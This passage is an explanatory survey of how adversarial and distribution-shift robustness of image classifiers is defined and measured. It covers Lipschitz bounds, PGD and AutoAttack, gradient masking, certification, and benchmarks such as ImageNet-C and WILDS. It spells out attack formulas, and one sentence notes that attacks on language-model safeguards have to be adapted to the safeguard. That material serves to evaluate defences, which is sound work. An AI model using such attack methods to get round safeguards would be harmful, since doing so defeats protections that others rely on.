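The limit guarantees that the label stays the same only when the winning score is far enough ahead. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3, and each can change by at most 4 for every unit of change in the input. With ε = 0.2, the higher score can fall to 4.2 and the lower can rise to 3.8, so the label cannot change. At ε = 0.25 the two scores could meet, so the guarantee no longer holds. Leino and colleagues use this reasoning to decide when their model should abstain. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built around such limits, calls a model certifiable if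 a program can supply, for a given input, a radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change.

Some researchers use L alone as a robustness score. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses L, calculated from the networks' parameters, to measure global robustness. But L is hard to compare between models. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles both L and the winning score's lead, so every label and safe radius stays the same.

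The reverse implication does not hold, because a label can stay the same while the scores change a lot. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) give the example of a blurry digit that a model rates 51% likely to be a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the label may flip although the output has hardly changed. If it raises the figure to 91%, the label stays the same although the output has changed a lot. They argue that the real fault is the large change in output, not the flipped label. That is reasonable if people use the probabilities, but a car that acts on the label is affected only when the label flips.

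They also compared the definitions on trained networks, using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a requirement holds for every permitted change. They tested the Lipschitz requirement and a weaker one they call standard robustness, which requires that the output change by no more than a fixed amount. If a network meets a Lipschitz limit of L, its output changes by at most L × ε. Meeting a fixed limit doesn't guarantee any particular L, because a small change in the output can still be large relative to an even smaller change in the input.

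For networks trained towards the Lipschitz requirement, the table gives the share of 200 test images for which each requirement held. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

| Requirement | Clothing images | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Output changes by at most 10 | 100% | 97% |
| Label stays correct | 34% | 4.5% |
| Lipschitz, with L = 10 | 0% | 0% |

The same clothing network is therefore completely robust, about one-third robust or not robust at all, depending on the definition. The fixed limit was easy to meet because it let scores move by up to 10 points, enough to swap the ranking of two classes with close scores. These networks were tiny, with 30 units in their main layer, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern classifiers.

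### Random changes

The probabilistic definition requires a model to withstand nearly every permitted change, rather than every one. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines local probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same when the input changes at random within ε. The tester has to specify how the random changes are generated. Zhao compares the new prediction with the model's original one, whereas *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it with the correct label, so a wrong prediction that stays the same counts as robust only under Zhao's definition.

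If a prediction is constant within ε, its probabilistic robustness is 100% for any choice of random changes within ε. Tibo and colleagues note that the reverse holds for well-behaved models when the changes are evenly spread, so a robustness of exactly 100% then means that no permitted change alters the prediction. However, sampling can never establish that the robustness is exactly 100%.

Random testing can establish an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent random changes to an image and the model gives the same answer every time. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Testing 10,000 changes without a failure would lower the limit to about 0.03%. The limit applies only to that image and that way of choosing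 changes.

It also doesn't measure the effect of a change that somebody has chosen. In the earlier example of an image with 3,072 numbers, an attacker could raise the loss by about 3 by changing each number by 0.01 in the harmful direction. If a coin flip decides each direction instead, the effects mostly cancel and the loss typically moves by about 0.06. To match the attacker, all 3,072 coin flips would have to come out in the harmful direction, which will not happen even in a billion draws.

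Casadio and colleagues found a gap of this kind. When they changed images at random, the correct class kept a probability above 0.52 more than 98% of the time. On a small network with ordinary training, however, the verifier could confirm that the label stayed correct under every permitted change for only 1.5% of the clothing images. The networks differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but Casadio and colleagues considered the sampled scores deceptive enough to leave out of their main analysis.

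Whether that matters depends on who or what is making the changes. Zhao argues that the worst case is the right standard for security, but that in ordinary use it is enough to keep the failure rate below an acceptable level. Requiring robustness to most changes may also reduce accuracy less than requiring it to all of them, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). These are good reasons to use probabilistic robustness for something like sensor noise, provided that the random changes resemble the real noise. Noise spread evenly within ε is easy to generate, but it does not resemble rain on a lens.

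Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that probabilistic robustness scores are hard to interpret. A tester must choose how many failures to tolerate for each image and how much confidence to require in each estimate, then report the share of images that pass. A shared benchmark could at least make these choices uniform. Zhao found none for probabilistic robustness in early 2025, but *PRBench* (2025) introduced one that November.

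## Measuring the worst case: attacks and proofs

To measure robust accuracy directly, a tester would have to try every permitted change to every test image, and there are far too many. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common limit lets every value move by up to 8 in either direction. That leaves 17 options for each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of each image. So testers either attack the model, by searching for a change that makes it err, or try to prove that no such change exists.

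### What an attack and a proof can establish

If an attack succeeds on an image, the model is not robust there. If it fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been too weak, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A valid proof shows that the model is robust at an image, but a failed attempt may only mean that the method was too crude, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound.

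Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 unaltered images correctly. An attack makes it misclassify altered versions of 30 of these, and a proof method confirms that 40 of the other 55 are safe. The robust accuracy is then between 40% and 55%, with 15 images undecided. A stronger attack that succeeded on 6 of the undecided images would lower the upper bound to 49%, and a better proof method that confirmed 4 of them would raise the lower bound to 44%. Papers often report only the upper bound and call it robust accuracy.

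A complete verifier, which always returns either a proof or a counterexample, would close the gap. But *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time of every known method that solves all cases can become impractically long as the network grows.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step:

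x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and ε the largest permitted change to each pixel value. ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The three-pixel image in the opening section had a gradient of 2, −3 and 0. With ε = 0.04, FGSM brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by 0.04 each, which should raise the loss by about 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.20. No other change within the limit has a larger estimated effect.

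The estimate is reliable only close to the original image. If the loss peaks when a pixel is 0.02 brighter and then falls, a step of 0.04 overshoots the peak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest permitted image. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.04 and α is 0.03. One step takes it to 0.53. Another in the same direction would take it to 0.56, so the projection reduces it to 0.54. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the pixel to 0.51. Under the maximum norm, the projection limits each pixel's change to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it scales down the whole change if its length exceeds ε.

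Testers often run PGD from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck at a low peak of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the searches ended at different altered images but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

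### AutoAttack

A model's score under PGD depends partly on choices the tester makes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that two of these choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, often make a model look more robust than it is.

Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size η as it goes. It also carries over part of the previous movement:

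z = Π(xₖ + η × sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 × (z − xₖ) + 0.25 × (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The formulas are for the maximum norm. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. When it does so, it also restarts from the best image found so far.

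The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the model's scores. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the highest belongs to the correct class. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes no decision, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein use a different loss, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the raw scores):

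DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example it is −(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the model is wrong.

Croce and Hein compared these attacks on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced it to 48.53%. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more than the step rule, and on many of these models PGD with cross-entropy was much weaker than the strongest gradient attack.

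AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, also for nine classes
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient: it tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that make the model do worse, and stops after 5,000 queries

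An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because different attacks often break different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 50, 70% of the images withstand each attack alone, but only 50% withstand both.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as a final one.

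### When a defence hides the gradient

A defence can defeat gradient attacks without making the model more robust, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD doesn't move. But slightly larger changes can still cause errors, because brightening a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, then using it to alter the image given to the real model.

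Masking can be unintentional. Croce and Hein found a published model for CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) whose scores were so large that its gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the model's decisions.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Athalye and colleagues identified masking as a systematic failure and broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences, but a year later Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness.

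A more recent case is Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines a network's internal results for noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It had withstood several leading attacks, and attacks on it produced noise resembling the attacker's target class, which looked like evidence that its gradients were meaningful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combines results. Attacks they designed for this defence lowered its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

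They also had to correct their own evaluation, because a bug in an earlier version had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Testers should therefore check the size of every successful change separately from the attack code.

*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Attacks adapted to these defences made Hyperprior's accuracy collapse, but only slightly reduced the accuracy of another defence that produces more realistic reconstructions. But at a perturbation limit of 16/255, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes did better than attacks using the true one, which suggests some gradient masking at that limit.

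Evaluations of language-model safeguards must also use attacks adapted to the safeguard being tested, because resistance to a fixed set of known attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard will resist an attacker who has studied it.

### A protocol for attack evaluations

The tester should begin by stating the threat model: what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much, and how often they may query the model. Measured accuracy can depend heavily on these assumptions. The best CIFAR-10 network in Mądry and colleagues' paper kept 46% accuracy against attackers with full access to it, but more than 64% against attackers who had to prepare their changes on other networks. Full access is the safer assumption for testing a defence, because a defence that relies on a secret design fails once the design leaks.

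AutoAttack is a reasonable starting point, but the tester should then look for any part of the defence that could block or distort the gradient, and build an attack that avoids that part. If the defence uses randomness, a single run may succeed or fail by luck, so Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws.

The next task is to check that the search has converged, meaning that more effort would not find many more errors. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) includes several such checks:

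- Attacks with many steps should do more damage than attacks with one.
- Accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows.
- A large enough limit should reduce accuracy to almost zero.

A loss that levels off does not prove that the attack has found the worst case. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off well below the highest loss available, so the tester should also vary the step size, the loss and the starting point. The large-limit check is more reliable. As the last section showed, true robust accuracy on ten classes cannot exceed about 10% at an ε of 0.5, so if a model still scores 60%, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

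Attacks that don't use gradients provide another check. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who can only query it, so if a query-only attack does more damage, something is probably wrong with the gradient. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* reports gradient masking in two earlier defences on these grounds.

Automated checks can miss gradient masking. One sign of masking that Talluri's tool, AUTO-ART, checks for is an average gradient size above 0.1. This check would miss the CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients, although the tool also compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't.

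Testers should record which version of the attack software they used. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 open-source tools and found that the main code of only five had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The median tool became inactive after about 3.4 years. Inactive tools may still work, but they are less likely to include recent attacks or run correctly with current machine learning software.

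### Attacks with impossible inputs

Attacks designed for images can produce nonsense when applied to tables of data. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a tree-based model that detects attacks on computer networks. The model used four features of each connection: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection's state. Each possible protocol or state had its own column, with a 1 if it applied and a 0 if it didn't. The model was 99.74% accurate.

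HopSkipJump, an image attack that only queries the model, changed 81.8% of the model's predictions on 1,000 connections. But it used impossible inputs, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that must hold 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues repaired the altered records by rounding numbers and keeping a single protocol and state in each, the attack changed 42.9% of predictions.

They also discounted results according to how far the altered records were from the originals and how many rules they broke. This reduced the unrepaired attack's result from 81.8% to 0.12%. The lower figure comes from penalising unrealistic inputs, not from searching for realistic ones, so it does not show that realistic attacks would almost always fail. A2PM, an attack built for tables, changed 89.2% of predictions and needed no discount. It took less than a second, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

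The wrong attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. On the combined robustness score, which runs from 0 to 100, the model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case with the unrepaired attacks, which the tool rates as "very robust" and "robust". With attacks suited to tables, the scores were 65 and 13, and the worst case was rated "not robust". Another query-based attack, ZOO, changed no predictions, so someone who ran only ZOO would have thought the model perfectly robust. ZOO probably failed because it estimates gradients from small changes to the input, and a tree-based model's output stays constant between thresholds.

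This result comes from one model with four features, and the repairs ensured only that each record had a valid format. A connection with an altered protocol and byte count might no longer be an attack, so the model's new answer could be right. Silva and colleagues suggest adding rules about how features depend on each other, which would address part of this problem.

### Proof by bound propagation

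Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can produce from the permitted inputs. For example, suppose a toy network has two input pixels, 0.5 and 0.2, and one layer that calculates their sum, 0.7, and their difference, 0.3. The correct class leads by the sum minus the difference, 0.4. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the sum lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the difference between 0.2 and 0.4. The lead is then at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

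With a limit of 0.15, the sum lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and the difference between 0 and 0.6. The method combines the lowest possible sum with the highest possible difference, so the calculated lead could be as low as −0.2, and the proof fails. No single image can have both of those values. The answer is still safe because the first pixel cancels out, so the lead is always twice the second pixel, which makes it at least 0.1. The method can prove robustness only for limits below 0.1, although the model is robust for any limit below 0.2.

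In a deep network these errors can build up from layer to layer. Tighter methods keep track of how each value depends on the original pixels, but they take longer. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a November 2026 paper, does this for one network. It counts an image as certified only if the correct class has a proven lead over every other class, and the network's training loss uses these leads.

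Using the Lipschitz limits from the last section takes less computation, because a network with a known limit needs only one run to produce a guaranteed radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but that lead vanished within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The network with a built-in limit had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24. A large lead is therefore evidence of robustness only if the tester knows how fast it can shrink. The approach has not worked well on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because their standard attention layers have no Lipschitz limit.

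### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any network because it needs only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original network, so users have to deploy the slower voting version.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the winning class's share of the vote over all possible noise, and p₂ the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Moving the image by a distance r changes either position by at most r/σ. The runner-up can therefore catch up only if 2r/σ is at least as large as the gap between the two positions, which gives a guaranteed radius of

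R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in the Euclidean norm. Testers often make the cautious assumption that all the other votes go to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.25, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% share gives 0.58.

The heavy computation comes from estimating p₁. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to pick the winning class and another 10,000 to estimate its share. Certifying the full test set of 10,000 images this way takes 101 million runs of the network. The formula then uses a lower bound on p₁ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is below 50%, the classifier returns no prediction.

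Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the cautious estimate is about 99.93%, which caps the radius at 0.80 when σ is 0.25. With 100,000 votes, the cap would rise only to about 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee is also statistical, so with a 0.1% error rate per image, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

If all 3,072 values change equally, a Euclidean radius of 0.25 allows each to change by only about 1/255, whereas a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows each to change by up to 8/255.

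The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for Leino and colleagues' method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that radius. Some programs also underestimate the Lipschitz limit, which makes every guaranteed radius too large. Testers can catch many such errors by attacking the certified images, since a single success disproves a certificate that claims certainty.

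### Scores in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images and limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
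|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The top CIFAR-10 score is up from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 under weaker attacks. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and further gains may require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a projection that raising robust accuracy from 74% to a plateau of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much.

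Making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy. The last column overstates the drop, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared only models of exactly the same design, clean accuracy was on average 4.0 to 14.0 points lower for the robust ones, depending on the category. The ordinary models' figures came from published results, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

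All four leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to a trained network that removes small deviations of its internal values from their average. Such a step could also mask gradients, so the paper includes an adapted attack designed to avoid triggering it. Most of the improvement remained under this attack, but the test used a much smaller network than the leaderboard models, whose scores are still best read as upper bounds.

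Certified accuracy is lower than accuracy measured under attack, and it is rising slowly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 points over the best earlier results for standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

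*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.75, with 85.4% clean accuracy, and 61.9% on the NIH chest X-rays at a radius of 0.5. The 44.3% and RobustBench's 87.28% come from different models and different radii, so they are not bounds on the same quantity.

### Robust in one norm, weak in another

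A model that scores high under one norm may score lower under another. Talluri took ten CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench ranks by the maximum norm and attacked them under several norms. Their accuracy was 12.3 points below their maximum-norm score when averaged over the norms, and 23.5 points below under the worst norm. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points.

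The models were usually weakest against attacks limited by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Talluri's largest L1 limit, 10, lets an attacker turn ten colour values from fully dark to fully bright, whereas a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 forbids any change of that size. The models had trained against small changes to many values, not large changes to a few.

The size of the gap depends on the limits set on changes to the input, because no rule makes a limit in one norm equivalent to a limit in another. If Talluri had set a smaller L1 limit, the worst-case score would have been higher. Talluri also used only one L1 attack, so stronger L1 attacks might widen the gap.

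## Measuring performance on corrupted and naturally different data

An attack has to search for new altered images for each model. Many benchmarks instead give every model the same images, which their makers have either altered by a fixed procedure or collected from a new source. The scores do not depend on the strength of a search, but they apply only to the kinds of change the benchmark includes.

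### ImageNet-C and its two scores

The best-known set of altered images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made from ImageNet photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
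- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. They supply four other types, including dirt or rain spattered on the lens, for adjusting a model before the test.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the errors would depend mostly on the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network that they chose as a reference:

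CE = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities)

CE stands for corruption error, and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. The relative version subtracts each model's clean error (its error rate on unaltered images) from its error rates in both the numerator and the denominator. It measures how much corruption raises a model's error rate, relative to how much it raises AlexNet's.

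The table uses AlexNet's real error rates, averaged over the five severities, and two invented models. It covers only fog and brightness to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model | Clean error | Error in fog | Error with changed brightness | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 81.9% | 56.5% | 100 | 100 |
| A | 20% | 60% | 36% | 68.5 | 113.6 |
| B | 40% | 65% | 46% | 80.4 | 55.6 |

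Model A's corruption error is 60 ÷ 81.9 = 73.3% for fog and 36 ÷ 56.5 = 63.7% for brightness, an average of 68.5%. Fog adds 40 points to A's error and 38.4 to AlexNet's, so A's relative score for fog is 104.2%. Brightness adds 16 points to A's error and 13 to AlexNet's, which gives 123.1%. Model B's error rises by only 25 points for fog and 6 for brightness, so B has the better relative score, although A makes fewer mistakes in every column.

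The relative score can also give a lot of weight to mild corruptions. AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under the brightness corruption, so each extra point of error there adds 7.7 points to a model's relative corruption error, compared with 2.6 for fog.

The two scores also rank real networks differently. ResNet-50, which is newer and much more accurate than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that later networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images. Some designs did improve on both scores. ResNeXt-50, with a clean error only one point below ResNet-50's, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

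Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and reports the plain average error next to the mCE.

### New test sets from the same source

The mildest natural shift comes from repeating the original data collection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original.

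Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could explain a difference of only about one point on test sets of this size.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If almost ten years of tuning against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images had inflated the old scores, these models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the models kept almost the same ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the photographs they had gathered, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original level.

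### Other hospitals, cameras and places

Larger natural shifts occur when people use a model somewhere new. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts, and the table below shows four of them. The "familiar" column shows performance without the shift.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
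| Naming animals in wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | Camera | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat (GlobalWheat) | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites (FMoW) | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

F1 combines missed animals with false identifications, and averaging it over species makes rare animals count as much as common ones.

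A model can score lower on shifted data partly because that data is harder, not only because it is unfamiliar. Wheat grows more densely in some countries than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count, so a model might do badly on North American fields even if it had trained on them. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that the two scores being compared should come from the same test data. For wheat and satellite images, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the test regions and compared its score with the first model's. For tissue slides, the two scores come from different hospitals' slides, so part of the 22.9-point gap could reflect harder slides.

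These gaps are not typical of natural shifts, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets where performance did not fall substantially, such as one on recognising objects from cars in different locations.

### Effective robustness

If accurate models do better on new data anyway, a high score there may show only that a model is accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by fitting a line to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data from clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

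effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet can serve as an example:

predicted accuracy on the new images = 1.11 × accuracy on the old images − 20.2

Suppose model X scores 75% on the old images and 65% on the new ones. The line predicts 63.05% on the new images, so X has an effective robustness of about 2 points. Model Y scores 82% and 70.5%. The line predicts 70.82%, so Y's effective robustness is about −0.3 points. Y is still more accurate than X on the new images, but no more accurate than the line predicts from its accuracy on the old images.

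A straight line like this works only for mid-range accuracies. For a model with 15% clean accuracy, it predicts an accuracy of −3.6%. Taori and colleagues avoid this by fitting the line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy on the new images falls. If a developer alters Y so that it scores 70% on the old images and 60% on the new ones, the line predicts 57.5% and effective robustness is +2.5, but accuracy on the new images has fallen by 10.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy from the unaltered model, which they call relative robustness, and consider an alteration useful only if both figures are positive.

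The distinction mattered when Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. One test used groups of neighbouring video frames and counted a model's worst answer in each group. Models trained to resist small pixel attacks beat the line there by 6.7 points on average, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones. On Recht and colleagues' new images, the models above the line were mainly ones trained on far more data, and they beat it only slightly. The best example Taori and colleagues list was 2.1 points above the line. Another network, trained on about 300 times as much data as usual, was 0.23 points below it.

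### Why shifted accuracy follows clean accuracy

For many shifts, the line fits closely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with added fog, and 0.984 for the satellite images. Training a model for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it.

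They explain this with a simplified problem. Two classes form round clouds of points in d-dimensional space, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends on the distance from the boundary to the clouds' centres, measured in units of the clouds' spread. The function Φ⁻¹, which also appears in the formula for randomized smoothing, converts an accuracy into that distance.

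The shift then does three things. It multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly moves the points towards it or away from it. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

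and the error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 97.7% clean accuracy has a distance of 2.0, which falls to 1.4, or 91.9% accuracy. A model with 84.1% has a distance of 1.0, which falls to 0.7, or 75.8%. The ratio is the same for every model, so all the models lie on one line.

Photographs are far more complicated than two round clouds, but the argument shows that the line depends on the shift being unrelated to the models being tested. An attacker chooses the direction of the push to suit each model, so models with similar clean accuracy can have very different scores under attack. The line can also fail if a model's training data contained information about the shift.

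### Where the line fails

Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset, is the clearest case where accuracy on familiar data fails to predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A figure for effective robustness means little here, because a model could land 20 points above or below any fitted line without any treatment to make it more robust.

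Some synthetic corruptions also break the linear relationship. For ordinary Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. Such noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same way as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This supports their simplified account, in which the relationship holds only if the shift preserves the overall pattern of variation in the data.

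The way researchers choose test images can also make the relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on those images nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least 8 points of accuracy on these images. The images were therefore hard mainly for networks like the one used to select them.

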